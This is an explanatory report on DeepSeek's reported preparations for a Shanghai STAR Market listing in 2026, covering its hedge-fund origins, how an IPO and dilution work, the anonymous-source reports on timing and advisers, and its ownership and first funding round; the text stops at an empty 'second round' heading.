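# DeepSeek's preparations for a stock market listing in 2026

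## DeepSeek, its founder's hedge fund, and what going public means

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, in eastern China, that develops large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots. Since July 2026 several news organisations have reported that it is preparing an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. The shares would reportedly trade on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies. Nearly all the detail comes from unnamed sources, and DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan. In late October TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had completed a large private fundraising and was speeding up preparations for a possible Shanghai listing early in 2027. This account is current to 23 October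 2026, and further steps may have followed.

A listing would be a sharp change for a company that took no money from outside investors in its first three years.

### The laboratory and the fund

Liang Wenfeng, who founded and controls DeepSeek, came to artificial intelligence from finance. He studied engineering at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou and in the mid-2010s co-founded High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund. Hedge funds invest pooled money for institutions and wealthy clients, and quantitative funds choose their trades largely by using mathematical models fitted to past prices and other market data. High-Flyer used machine learning to do this, so it was hiring researchers and buying processors for training neural networks years before it turned to language models.

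Liang set up DeepSeek in 2023 and financed it through High-Flyer until early 2026, according to *China's DeepSeek hires dealmaker as CFO ahead of possible IPO* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. A hedge fund's management firm typically charges clients a yearly fee and keeps a share of any profit. DeepSeek's money presumably came from this income, which belongs to the firm's owners, and not from the clients' capital. How much High-Flyer spent on DeepSeek is not public.

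The fund also supplied hardware. In 2021 High-Flyer began building a computing cluster called Fire-Flyer 2, with 10,000 Nvidia A100 processors, according to a 2024 paper by DeepSeek's engineers. In October 2022 the United States restricted the sale of such chips to China. A new laboratory without a stock of them would have had to rent capacity or use weaker chips, and would probably have needed investors to pay for it from the start.

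*就等梁文锋敲钟了* (2026), an article by the Chinese venture-capital news site 投资界, reports that Liang turned away one group of investors after another, even in the two busiest years of fundraising for Chinese language-model companies. It says he worried that outside shareholders would interfere with strategy and push the company into early commercialisation and a stock market listing. That worry has a basis, because accepting venture capital gives a founder something close to a deadline. A venture fund usually has to return its backers' money after about ten years, and to do that it must sell its stakes, either to another company or on an exchange.

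The IPO preparations that Bloomberg reported in July 2026 are therefore a little odd, coming only weeks after DeepSeek closed its first outside fundraising. 投资界 argues that Liang has not changed his mind about investors and has only accepted that DeepSeek now needs more money to compete. This is the outlet's interpretation, not a statement by Liang, but it is consistent with his requirement that the first outside investors agree not to sell for five years.

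With no outside owners to satisfy, DeepSeek was under little pressure to make money. The Information, an American technology news site, reported in August 2026 that the company's revenue for the first seven months of the year was about 475 million yuan ($70.7 million), roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025. That implies 2025 revenue of about 48 million yuan ($7 million). The reported figures come from two people with knowledge of the company's finances, and no auditor has publicly confirmed them. Even if they are somewhat inaccurate, DeepSeek's revenue was very small for such a well-known company. In early 2025, according to AsiaOne, its low-cost models had made investors doubt American companies' claims that advanced AI required enormous spending.

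Without outside investors, DeepSeek's employees had no outside price by which to judge their stock options. Technology companies commonly give employees these options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed now. They pay off only if the shares become worth more than that price. According to 金融界's *传DeepSeek拟登陆科创板，聘请中信证券筹备IPO* (2026), an article on a Chinese finance portal, DeepSeek's options failed to gain value while competitors offered high pay and options of their own, and several core researchers left. The first private fundraising, in June 2026, put an outside price on the company. After an IPO, trading would update that price every day the exchange is open.

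### What an IPO does

Reed, an invented company, has 8 million shares, of which its founder owns 6 million and its staff own 2 million. To pay for a factory, Reed creates 2 million new shares and sells them to the public at 10 yuan each, which raises 20 million yuan before fees.

| Holder | Shares before | Stake before | Shares after | Stake after | Value at 10 yuan a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
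| Founder | 6 million | 75% | 6 million | 60% | 60 million yuan |
| Staff | 2 million | 25% | 2 million | 20% | 20 million yuan |
| Public | none | 0% | 2 million | 20% | 20 million yuan |
| Total | 8 million | 100% | 10 million | 100% | 100 million yuan |

The founder has sold nothing, but the founder's stake has fallen from 75% to 60% because the company issued new shares to others. This is called dilution, and it doesn't necessarily make the founder poorer. The founder owns a smaller part of a company that now has 20 million yuan more in the bank, and at the offer price the founder's 6 million shares are still worth 60 million yuan, as they were before the sale. Existing holders do lose money if the company sells the new shares too cheaply or wastes the proceeds.

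The company receives money only from the sale of new shares. If Reed's staff sold 1 million of their own shares in the same offering, they would receive the 10 million yuan from that sale, and the founder's percentage would not change any further. Companies sometimes combine the two kinds of sale, so the total size of an offering can be larger than the amount the company receives. Reed also receives nothing from later trading. If the price fell to 5 yuan the next day, Reed would keep its 20 million yuan and the new shareholders would bear the loss.

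Reed's pre-money valuation, its value before the new investment, is 8 million shares at 10 yuan each, or 80 million yuan. Adding the 20 million yuan of new money gives a post-money valuation of 100 million yuan. The new investors' stake is their 20 million yuan divided by the post-money valuation, or 20%. Dividing by the pre-money valuation by mistake would give 25%.

Private fundraisings work in the same way. *DeepSeek IPO looms as it chases a $71bn valuation* (Dina, 2026) compares the pre-money valuation under discussion in July, about $71 billion, with roughly $50 billion in June, and reports a rise of about 40% in six weeks. One round's post-money valuation can fairly be compared with the next round's pre-money valuation if the company issues no shares in between. However, the size of the rise depends on how the June figure is rounded. AsiaOne gives it as more than $50 billion, and 投资界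 as nearly 400 billion yuan. Dina reports 480 billion yuan for July, which is only about a fifth more than 投资界's June figure.

Each share normally carries one vote. With 75% of the shares, Reed's founder could pass any resolution alone. With 60%, the founder can still pass ordinary resolutions, such as the yearly decision on dividends. But Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes at a shareholders' meeting for the most important decisions, such as a merger or a change to the company's articles, so the founder may now need other shareholders' support for those. Some companies avoid this with weighted voting rights, which give some shares more votes than others. If each of the founder's shares carried five votes, the founder would have 30 million of the 34 million votes, about 88%, while owning 60% of the company.

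Going public also requires disclosure. Before the sale, Reed must publish a prospectus, a document that sets out its audited accounts, its business, its main owners and the risks it faces. Afterwards it must keep reporting its results and announce events that could move the share price. Competitors and governments can read all this too. DeepSeek has had no such duty. 东方财富网's *消息人士：DeepSeek已启动科创板上市筹备 正大量招人* (2026), which republishes an article from the 21st Century Business Herald, a Chinese financial newspaper, repeats the 475 million yuan revenue figure but warns that it does not come from the company's accounts and that readers should wait for an audit or a prospectus. Reuters reported in September that DeepSeek planned to hire its first chief financial officer, the executive who usually oversees accounts and disclosure.

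### What kinds of evidence there are

Until a prospectus appears, the claims about venue, timing and advisers rest on weaker evidence from unnamed people. These people may well be in a position to know. The two who told Reuters about the finance chief had knowledge of the matter but no permission to speak publicly, according to AsiaOne. In September, a reporter at the 21st Century Business Herald asked people close to the matter about the news that DeepSeek had hired CITIC Securities, a large Chinese brokerage, to prepare the listing. A check by a second newsroom gives a claim more weight, though the two newsrooms may have spoken to the same people. The many websites that merely repeated the Reuters story add no further evidence.

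Unnamed sources can also be right about a plan that then changes. On 25 July, Fortune (2026) carried a report that DeepSeek had paused its second private fundraising, with the caution that talks remained fluid and the company might still go ahead. According to a report relayed by TechNode, the round had closed by October at $15 billion, nearly twice the original target. A report that DeepSeek plans to list in early 2027 deserves the same caution. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters in September, and in October it declined to comment on its fundraising, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026). This silence is little help, because a company might keep quiet whether it was preparing to list or had no settled plan.

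Records are more reliable, because a named company or office is responsible for them, but they cover less. 中财网's *DeepSeek据报备战科创板IPO 相关参股公司有望受益* (2026) cites a stock exchange announcement of 16 July in which Korrun, a listed Chinese luggage maker, disclosed an indirect holding of 0.0114% of DeepSeek. The announcement is good evidence of the holding but doesn't indicate when an IPO might happen. A missing record is harder to interpret. Before a company applies to list in mainland China, a securities firm prepares it through a period of pre-listing tutoring, which the firm must register with the local office of the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC). The 21st Century Business Herald's reporter checked the website of the CSRC's Zhejiang office in September and found no entry for DeepSeek. That is evidence against any claim that DeepSeek had already registered, but the company could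 have done so the following week.

The public listing rules establish with near certainty what DeepSeek would have to do to list, but not whether it will. Earlier listings by other Chinese technology companies give an idea of how long the process takes and how investors behave, though there are few of them and none closely matches a laboratory funded by a hedge fund. The tutoring period lasts at least three months, according to 东方财富网, so an application before the end of 2026 would have required registration by the end of September, unless the regulator made an exception. The estimate of $7 million for DeepSeek's 2025 revenue is much less certain, because it depends on a rounded "tenfold" from two people whom only The Information can question.

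## What unnamed sources said about venue, timing and advisers

In early June 2026, DeepSeek was about to close its first private fundraising and had made no statement about any listing plans, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek Slated to Raise $7 Billion in Maiden Funding Round*. The first reports of a plan came about six weeks later, with several newsrooms publishing versions within days of each other.

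### The July reports

On Tuesday 14 July, Bloomberg was the first to report that DeepSeek had begun preparing to list in mainland China, citing people familiar with the matter. The Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報財經新聞 summarised the story in *DeepSeek據報已籌備A股IPO 最快今年申請上市*. The sources said DeepSeek planned to apply in 2026 so that its shares could start trading in 2027. One said the company was talking to accounting and investment-banking advisers. The sources also said that discussions were continuing, the timetable could change, and success would depend on market conditions and DeepSeek's own results.

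According to a second summary of the Bloomberg story, by the mainland financial news site 华尔街见闻, DeepSeek was working with an accounting firm and hoped to finish its financial statements, which it needed before it could apply, by the end of December. It would then apply at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, a slightly looser target than an application in 2026. Bloomberg may have revised its story during the day, or the two newsrooms may have condensed it differently.

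It is unclear which accounts the sources meant by the December target. The Chinese financial year ends on 31 December, so full 2026 accounts could not be finished by then. Any statements ready in time would have to cover a period ending earlier, for example at the end of June or September. In September an investment banker told the 21st Century Business Herald that DeepSeek might prefer to show investors a complete year of results, according to 东方财富网. The alternative, common among AI companies, is to quote annualised revenue, which scales up a recent month or quarter to a full year. The banker was speculating, and the newspaper did not link the banker to DeepSeek. But the idea is plausible, because DeepSeek's revenue was reportedly growing so fast that a full 2026 would look far better than 2025. To apply with audited results for the whole of 2026, DeepSeek would have to wait until at least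 2027.

Work on the accounts is also not strong evidence of an IPO by itself. DeepSeek was negotiating with private investors in the same weeks, and investors who are asked for billions of yuan want reliable accounts too.

Two more reports came within about a day of Bloomberg's. The Information reported that DeepSeek was planning a potential public offering in Shanghai in 2027. *中國AI巨頭DeepSeek準備明年在上海上市* (2026), from Taiwan's Central News Agency, again cited people familiar with the matter, who said DeepSeek was discussing a Shanghai listing with investors and banks, planned to apply by the end of the year, and could go public in the second quarter of 2027 at the earliest.

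Reuters followed in the same week with the largest number of sources, in a report published by Asharq Al-Awsat as *China's DeepSeek to Raise Fresh Capital at $74 Billion Valuation*. Five people told Reuters that DeepSeek had started "early deliberations" on a possible IPO on the STAR Market. Only one of them gave a date, saying that DeepSeek had an internal target to complete an IPO filing in 2026. The sources said that the terms and timetable might change. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

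Early deliberations are much less advanced than the preparations Bloomberg described. A company that is still deliberating may decide against listing, but setting accountants a deadline means it has at least begun to spend money on the possibility. Both descriptions could be accurate, since DeepSeek could have ordered the accounts before it decided to list. Still, five people supported the more cautious description of early deliberations, which is the better guide to how far the plan had got by mid-July.

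Three of the five sources had also spoken to Reuters about the private fundraising, so they were probably involved in that deal or close to it, such as investors or their advisers. They may have known about the listing mainly from what DeepSeek was telling potential backers. If so, their accounts would be good evidence of what the company was promising but weaker evidence of what it had done.

### The fundraising stops and starts again

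Fan and Li (2026) reported for Bloomberg, in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, that the private round was disrupted at the end of July. DeepSeek had verbally told some prospective investors that they would not be signing agreements in the coming days, although they had expected to. Reuters relayed the story in *DeepSeek tells prospective investors of funding pause* but said it could not immediately verify it.

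The pause applied to the private round. In the same article, Fan and Li repeated that DeepSeek had begun preparing an IPO and might apply in 2026, so Bloomberg evidently had no information that the listing plan had changed.

The Chinese business magazine Caijing reported on 4 August that the round had resumed and that DeepSeek would sign the investment agreements late that month, according to Yicai's *China’s DeepSeek Restarts Paused Second Fundraiser at Pre-Money Valuation of USD74.1 Billion*. Yicai put the interruption at about a month, but Bloomberg reported that investors learned of the pause only days before 25 July, so ten days or two weeks seems more likely. Bloomberg also reported the restart, warning that size, timing and investors could still change, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek made AI cheap. Now it is raising $8bn and buying robots*.

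In the same week, DeepSeek appeared in a stock exchange filing as an investor in another company's Shanghai IPO. Citing the filing, Baptista reported for Reuters on 6 August that DeepSeek had put 140.8 million yuan into the share offering of Unitree, a robot maker also based in Hangzhou. The purchase is well documented, but it does not show whether DeepSeek will sell shares of its own.

### CITIC Securities and a finance chief

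The most specific claim about advisers came on 9 September, when Reuters reported that DeepSeek had "tapped" CITIC Securities to prepare an IPO on the STAR Market. Reuters cited two people with knowledge of the matter, who spoke anonymously because the discussions were private. They said DeepSeek aimed to begin the IPO process in 2026 but had not decided when to sell the shares, how much to raise or at what valuation. Neither DeepSeek nor CITIC immediately responded to requests for comment.

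The timing in this report is vaguer than in July, when one source told Reuters that DeepSeek aimed to complete a filing in 2026. By September the aim was to "begin the IPO process" in 2026, and for a mainland listing that process begins with pre-listing tutoring, well before the application. If DeepSeek registered for tutoring in December and applied the following spring, it would have begun the process in 2026 but missed the target reported in July. The change may only reflect different sources' wording. It could also mean that the plan had slipped, which is plausible because the private round had stopped for part of the summer.

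The 21st Century Business Herald checked the story with its own sources on the same day. The version that 东方财富网 republished follows Reuters closely and lists the same undecided points, so it is fairly weak confirmation on its own. But the 21st Century Business Herald also ran an article on 9 September whose headline said CITIC had already moved in to carry out due diligence, the check of a company's accounts, contracts and ownership before a deal or listing. Reuters had not reported this. The detail suggests that the newspaper had reached someone who knew about the work, and had done more than ask whether the Reuters story was true.

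Due diligence at DeepSeek would be substantial. CITIC would have to establish, among other things, how much High-Flyer spent on the laboratory and on what terms, who owns the processors the fund bought, and what rights the employees' stock options carry. Any of these questions could delay an application. If ownership of the processors were unclear, for instance, CITIC could not say which assets belonged to the company investors were buying into.

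A week later, Reuters reported that DeepSeek planned to appoint Yan Wentao as its first chief financial officer, according to AsiaOne. Reuters cited two people with knowledge of the matter. Yan, born in 1991, was a partner at GL Ventures, the venture-capital arm of the investment firm Hillhouse, which has no stake in DeepSeek. The Chinese venture-capital publication Zero2IPO lists MiniMax, a rival of DeepSeek, among his representative investments. DeepSeek and Hillhouse did not immediately respond to requests for comment, and Reuters could not immediately reach Yan.

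Yan's background would be more obviously useful for dealing with investors than for building an accounting department, and DeepSeek needed to do both while its private round was still open. An appointment would fit a listing plan well, but it would also make sense without one, because DeepSeek had just acquired its first outside shareholders, who would expect regular financial information.

Two people said DeepSeek intended to appoint Yan, but none of those involved confirmed this to Reuters. This evidence supports the first sentence of AsiaOne's article, which says DeepSeek plans to hire Yan, rather than the headline, which says it is hiring Yan.

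### Preparations speed up in October

The Wall Street Journal published the latest of these reports, which TechNode relayed, on 22 October. It gave early 2027 as a "possible" date for a Shanghai listing, the earliest in any of the reports.

The table lists what each of the main reports contributed. A dash means the report is not used here as evidence on that point.

| Report | Venue | Timing | Advisers and staff |
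|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, 14 July | Mainland China | Apply in late 2026 or early 2027, trade in 2027 | An accounting firm; talks with investment banks |
| The Information, 14 July | Shanghai | Offering in 2027 | – |
| CNA, 15 July | Shanghai | Apply by end of 2026, list in second quarter of 2027 at the earliest | Talks with banks |
| Reuters, mid-July | STAR Market | Complete filing in 2026 (one source) | – |
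| Reuters, 9 September | STAR Market | Begin process in 2026, offering date undecided | CITIC Securities |
| 21st Century Business Herald, 9 September | STAR Market | Begin process in 2026 | CITIC Securities, doing due diligence |
| Reuters, mid-September | STAR Market | – | Yan Wentao as finance chief |
| Wall Street Journal, 22 October | Shanghai | List early in 2027 | – |

The reports agree on venue, though some name only mainland China or Shanghai, whose exchange has a main board as well as the STAR Market. None of the newsrooms with its own sources pointed to a different exchange. Hong Kong appears only in China Money Network's *DeepSeek Prepares for $71 Billion IPO Amid Rising Valuation* (2026), which reworks an article from The Next Web and describes mainland China and Hong Kong as the venues the industry expected. Hong Kong was a reasonable guess for an outsider to make in July, because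 two other Chinese developers of language models, Z.ai and MiniMax, had listed there earlier in the year. But that guess carries little weight against five people who told Reuters in the same week that DeepSeek was considering the STAR Market.

The reports do conflict on timing, partly because readers and editors confuse an application with a listing. Dina, for example, first suggests that an IPO could come in 2026, but later says that DeepSeek could file in 2026 and was aiming for a debut in 2027. China Money Network likewise presents Bloomberg's target for the application as a possible IPO at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. No report in the table supports a first day of trading in 2026.

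The two reports disagree mainly about how early in 2027 the shares might trade. CNA's earliest date is 1 April, the first day of the second quarter. "Early in 2027" could mean January or March, and if it means March, the reports are only a few weeks apart. January looks very difficult. Even if CITIC had registered the tutoring on 10 September, just after the 21st Century Business Herald's search found no entry, the three-month minimum would have run to about 10 December. For a January debut, the exchange and the CSRC would then have had seven weeks at most to review the application, and DeepSeek would have had to sell the shares in the same period. If DeepSeek applied on 31 December, even a debut on the last day of March would leave only three months for the review and the sale. Unless the authorities made an exception for DeepSeek, the second quarter was more realistic, and any delay in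 registering would push the listing back further.

On advisers, only two newsrooms reported CITIC's role, and only Reuters reported Yan's appointment. The later reports don't contradict the earlier ones. Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek was talking to investment banks in July, and it would be natural for the company to have chosen one by September. None of the reports in the table names the accounting firm.

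Reuters cited five people in July, two people on CITIC and two people on Yan. Adding these figures could overcount the sources, because the same person may have spoken to Reuters on all three occasions.

Other articles contain no additional reporting on the listing. TechNode's *DeepSeek may file mainland IPO application this year* (2026) condenses Bloomberg's report, and TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026) condenses Reuters's. According to the first, the timetable is subject to change "because the discussions are private", which makes little sense. While condensing Bloomberg's report, the editor seems to have merged two points, that the timetable might change and that the sources wanted anonymity because the talks were private.

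### What "hired" can mean

Reuters wrote on 9 September that DeepSeek had "tapped" CITIC. In its report on Yan the following week, it wrote that DeepSeek had "hired" CITIC, but gave no new evidence for this. "Hired" sounds firmer and implies a signed contract to most readers. But companies take on securities firms in stages, and people involved may use either word at almost any stage.

Several firms usually compete for the work on a large listing. The company picks one and may at first tell it only verbally. The two sides sign a confidentiality agreement, which lets the firm's staff see the accounts, and often a short letter outlining the work and the fees. Due diligence can then start. The two sides normally sign the tutoring agreement once the firm has seen enough to believe that the company can be made ready. Contracts for the firm to sponsor the application and sell the shares come later.

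Outsiders can first see these preparations when the securities firm registers the tutoring, so the missing registration is compatible with the report that CITIC was doing due diligence. Together, the report and the missing registration place DeepSeek somewhere in the middle of the process in early September, with a firm chosen and at work. Anyone can repeat the search of the CSRC office's website, and a registration would settle CITIC's role without the need for unnamed sources.

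Until then, either side can usually withdraw without much public embarrassment. CITIC might find a problem in the accounts that would take a year to fix, or DeepSeek might decide it has enough private money and shelve the listing. DeepSeek could also hire other firms alongside CITIC, which is common in very large offerings because one firm may not want to take on all the risk of selling the shares. The September reports are therefore good evidence that CITIC was working towards a listing, but much weaker evidence that it will be the sponsor, or the only one, when DeepSeek applies.

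### Who might gain from a leak

Nearly all of these reports appeared while DeepSeek was trying to raise private money. Several groups stood to benefit from the reports, though the sources may just have been indiscreet.

DeepSeek and its existing shareholders are the most obvious beneficiaries of reports that an IPO is near. Private investors will usually pay more for shares they expect to be able to sell. For example, an investor who buys at a valuation of 500 billion yuan and believes the stock market will value the company at 750 billion a year later expects a gain of 50%. Without a listing, there would be no market price and perhaps no buyer. An early IPO would let shareholders from the first round report a higher value for their stakes, even though they had agreed not to sell for five years. Reports of an IPO also put pressure on hesitant investors, since the private round may be their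 last chance to buy before the public can.

CITIC would benefit if other companies learned that it had won one of the most sought-after listings in China, and a public report might make it more awkward for DeepSeek to switch to a competitor. A rival securities firm might leak the news to complicate the deal. DeepSeek's managers might have wanted the company's researchers to hear that their stock options could soon have a market price.

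There is some evidence that DeepSeek's leadership was not behind the leaks. According to Fan and Li, Liang suspended the multibillion-dollar private round partly because he was frustrated by online reports of what he had told investors during the first one. In a viral transcript attributed to him, which Bloomberg had not verified, he reportedly discussed the company's reliance on Nvidia chips and how far China lagged behind the United States in AI. After the restart, Caijing's sources said that both the company and its investors wanted the round to proceed quietly. Liang's reaction to the leaked remarks makes a deliberate publicity campaign seem less likely, but he could have been angry about the transcript and still have been happy for investors to read about an IPO.

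Leaked information can be true even if the source had a motive to leak it. If DeepSeek had told investors about an IPO it didn't intend to pursue, they would have had good reason to feel deceived, and some of them are companies it needs as partners. The motive matters more for details that are easy to exaggerate, such as timing. CITIC could have denied a false report about its role, but nobody can disprove in July that a company hopes to apply by December. People who want to sell shares have reason to mention the earliest defensible date, and "as soon as this year" and "early in 2027" both fit that description.

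The October report is a little less open to this suspicion because the private round had reportedly closed by then, so nobody needed to talk up a listing to fill it. Its sources may still have wanted to build interest in the IPO itself, and the listing date they gave was the hardest to meet.

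## Who owns and controls DeepSeek before a listing

According to a stock exchange document, Liang Wenfeng controlled 99.7% of DeepSeek in August 2026. Outside investors had put in about 31 billion yuan two months earlier, on terms known mainly from press reports. Liang's share of the company's value has to be estimated, but it is smaller than 99.7% because most of the equity is held by partnerships that he manages but does not wholly own.

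### The shareholder records

The best record of DeepSeek's ownership comes from the IPO of the robot maker Unitree, in which DeepSeek bought shares in August. The verification report on that share placement identified DeepSeek's owners, according to 虎嗅网's *梁文锋，为什么投王兴兴？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. 金融界's *宇树科技IPO定价出炉，梁文锋旗下DeepSeek获战略配售* (2026) reports that Liang held 31.0078% in his own name and controlled two limited partnerships, Ningbo Cheng'en and Hangzhou Chengli, which together held another 68.7129%. In a limited partnership, one partner manages the money and the others supply it without managing. Together, these holdings gave Liang control of 99.7207% of DeepSeek.

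The document names Liang as DeepSeek's actual controller, the term in Chinese securities rules for the person who in fact directs a company, and Cheng'en as its controlling shareholder. DeepSeek supplied the figures in a written statement, so they are the nearest thing to a company-confirmed account of its ownership. CITIC Securities sponsored Unitree's IPO, meaning it prepared the offering and vouched for the application, so it had probably seen DeepSeek's ownership papers a month before Reuters named it as DeepSeek's own adviser.

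Older registry data are less detailed. Exovera's profile of DeepSeek (2025), which the research company compiled from Chinese records, dates the legal entity, Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Basic Technology Research Company, to July 2023. In August 2023 the company changed its registered capital, the sum its owners formally commit, to 10 million yuan and recorded Cheng'en as its new investor. Chinese press reports from early 2025, based on registry data, listed Cheng'en as owning 99% and Liang as owning 1% in his own name. Other reports, citing corporate records from May 2024, put Liang's total interest at about 84%, including what he owned through other entities. The remaining 16% or so presumably belonged to his fellow investors in Cheng'en.

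The August record does not list High-Flyer as a holder, although *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's earlier funding had come entirely from High-Flyer's balance sheet. Registered capital of 10 million yuan, about $1.5 million, could not have covered the cost of training large models, so most of the money must have arrived in some other form, such as loans or extra contributions. If High-Flyer lent the money, it is a creditor of DeepSeek, not an owner. A High-Flyer company may have been the investor that Cheng'en replaced in August 2023, but it would have held its stake for only a few weeks.

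The August record also does not list a separate partnership for staff. Employees may have interests in Cheng'en, or only their options. The difference matters to other shareholders because options on new shares would dilute every holder, while options that Cheng'en honours from its own holding would dilute nobody outside it.

### What the first round cost

The price of the first private fundraising came out through Korrun, the luggage maker with the tiny indirect stake. Anhui Korrun's *Progress Announcement on Investment by Wholly-Owned Subsidiary with Professional Investment Institutions* (2026) records that a subsidiary signed an agreement on 29 May to put 40 million yuan into a fund called Tianjin Lisi Xingling. The July announcement followed the money further. According to 千龙网's *DeepSeek估值超3500亿元* (2026), the fund had collected 2.9 billion yuan and put all of it into Hangzhou Chengli,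 which gave it an indirect 0.8265% of DeepSeek. Dividing the money by the stake gives the value of the whole company:

2.9 billion yuan ÷ 0.8265% = about 350.9 billion yuan

This valuation is post-money because it is based on the stake the fund held after the new money came in. *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars, describes the filing as rare public evidence of the round's pricing. Korrun's share price rose so sharply from 15 to 17 July that exchange rules required the company to check its disclosures. Two of those three trading days came before the filing appeared on the evening of 16 July. Korrun then confirmed in an announcement that its earlier disclosures needed no correction.

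The list of investors comes from press reports. The stakes in this table are calculated from the reported amounts and the 350.88 billion yuan valuation. For Monolith, an investment firm, the table uses the 2.9 billion yuan in Korrun's filing instead of the rounded 3 billion in the press. It attributes the fund in that filing to Monolith because the fund's name contains Lisi, the firm's Chinese name.

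| Investor | Amount, billion yuan | Stake at the round's price |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 | 5.70% |
| Tencent | 10 | 2.85% |
| CATL and Puquan Capital | 5 | 1.42% |
| NetEase | 3 | 0.85% |
| JD.com | 3 | 0.85% |
| IDG Capital | 3 | 0.85% |
| Monolith | 2.9 | 0.83% |
| Loyal Valley Capital | 1.5 | 0.43% |
| Shixiang | 1.5 | 0.43% |
| National AI industry fund | 0.98 | 0.28% |
| Total | 50.88 | 14.50% |

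Tencent, NetEase and JD.com are large Chinese internet companies, and CATL makes batteries. Subtracting the total from the post-money valuation leaves almost exactly 300 billion yuan. Such a round number suggests that the parties agreed on it as the pre-money valuation, and that press reports of the individual amounts were roughly correct.

A 金融界 article gives DeepSeek's June valuation as both "over 350 billion yuan" and nearly 400 billion yuan. The second figure comes from Tianyancha, a commercial database of company information. Dina's range of $52 billion to $59 billion, which comes from Reuters, is the same two figures in dollars. The higher figure probably double-counts the 51 billion yuan that DeepSeek raised.

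The August ownership record supports the lower valuation. It shows 0.2793% of DeepSeek outside Liang's control. The national fund's reported 0.98 billion yuan would buy that share at a valuation of 350.88 billion yuan, but only 0.245% at 400 billion. China Money Network's *DeepSeek Plans $74 Billion Valuation Ahead of Onshore IPO* (2026) also gives a post-money valuation of $52 billion, citing filings by two Chinese investors.

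The round sold 14.5% of the company (50.88 billion yuan of new money divided by a post-money valuation of 350.88 billion yuan). Outsiders now own 8.8%, which excludes Liang's own contribution (30.88 ÷ 350.88). Liang's 20 billion yuan was about 39% of the money raised, although Dina calls it a controlling share of the raise. His control came from the shares he already had and from how the deal handled everyone else's shares.

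### Where Liang's 20 billion yuan went

The August record combines the two partnerships' stakes, but each can be estimated from the amounts invested. All the outside money except the national fund's reportedly went through Chengli. That is 29.9 billion yuan, or 8.52% of DeepSeek, which leaves 60.19% for Cheng'en. An error of a billion yuan in the reported amounts would shift about 0.3 percentage points from one partnership to the other.

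On these figures, the ratio of Liang's direct holding to Cheng'en's is 34 to 66, up from 1 to 99 in early 2025. The change would be exactly this if DeepSeek had raised its registered capital from 10 million to 15 million yuan and Liang alone had taken up the increase. His holding would have risen from 0.1 million to 5.1 million yuan, which is 34% of 15 million.

Liang doesn't seem to have bought into the round on the same terms as the other investors. At their price, his 20 billion yuan would have bought 5.7% of DeepSeek, but his stake seems to have grown by about 33 percentage points before their investment diluted it. If the 20 billion paid for the whole increase in capital, he bought a third of the company at a valuation of 60 billion yuan, less than a fifth of the outsiders' price. Or he may have acquired the shares separately, on other terms, and added the 20 billion without receiving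 any more. The records don't show which of these happened, or when. Liang's partners in Cheng'en had the most to lose from a cheap issue of shares to him, since it would have reduced their part of the company.

Liang's share of DeepSeek's value could be anywhere from 31%, if he owns none of Cheng'en, to 91%, if he owns all of it. The older figure of 84% for his total interest implies that he also owned about 84% of Cheng'en. If that hasn't changed, he owned about 81% or 82% of DeepSeek after the first round. The Next Web reports that the round roughly doubled his net worth to about $36 billion, whereas 81% of $52 billion would be about $42 billion. The two figures are compatible, because people who estimate private fortunes often mark down shares that the owner can't sell, but he may also own less of Cheng'en than in 2024.

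### What the outside investors bought

Tencent reportedly invested 10 billion yuan in Chengli in return for about a third of the partnership. Chengli used the pooled money to buy its stake in DeepSeek. Tencent therefore has a claim on about 2.85% of DeepSeek's value, but Chengli is the shareholder.

Chengli's managing partner decides how to vote Chengli's entire holding at DeepSeek shareholders' meetings. 金融界 identifies the partner as Hangzhou Chengce, an entity in which Liang holds 99% and a person named Tao Sha holds 1%. Chinese partnership law bars limited partners from running the business and, in return, limits their losses to the amount they committed. Tencent could therefore object to a DeepSeek decision but not vote against it.

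Korrun's investment is even more indirect. Its money went through a subsidiary, then the Monolith fund, then Chengli before reaching DeepSeek, and Korrun manages neither the fund nor Chengli.

Instead of votes, the investors get priority access to financial information and the first right to invest in later rounds, according to 金融界. The access is valuable because DeepSeek publishes no accounts, and the right to invest again let the June investors maintain their percentages when the company began raising money a few weeks later. Other press reports say the investors also agreed not to sell for five years, but 金融界 does not list that term. The evidence for it is weaker than for the partnership, which appears in two companies' disclosures.

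The national fund reportedly invested directly, and the 0.2793% left over in the August record strongly supports this. A direct shareholder in a Chinese company can normally vote in proportion to its capital, attend meetings and inspect the accounts. The fund could not block anything with so few votes, but it has a legal standing at DeepSeek that Tencent gave up, even though Tencent invested ten times as much.

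The partnership let Liang avoid giving outside investors the rights that venture investors normally negotiate, such as board seats and vetoes over new share issues or a sale of the company. He did not need it for voting control in 2026, because he would still have had about 91% of the votes if every outside investor had held shares directly. The partnership also protects his control if later funding dilutes his stake, because each new group of investors can go into a partnership that he manages. These protections might not survive a listing.

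### How Liang chose his investors

The terms must have deterred some investors. A venture fund with its own deadline would find a five-year lock-up hard to accept, especially with no vote on when the company lists or sells. Large companies can wait longer, and they may want DeepSeek as a supplier or customer as well as an investment. Tencent, NetEase, JD.com, CATL and CATL's affiliate together provided 21 billion of the 30.88 billion yuan from outsiders. Four investment firms provided just under 9 billion.

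Liang accepted investors with ties to his competitors. Tencent develops its own language models, and The Next Web describes Monolith as an early backer of Moonshot, another Chinese model developer. Monolith's investment is a little surprising given the information rights, unless DeepSeek limits what it shares. Liang seems to have cared more about discretion, since he halted the second round in July after his remarks to investors appeared online.

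All the investors the press has named are Chinese companies or firms that invest mainly in China. That could reflect Liang's preference, Beijing's preference, or American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI.

### The second round

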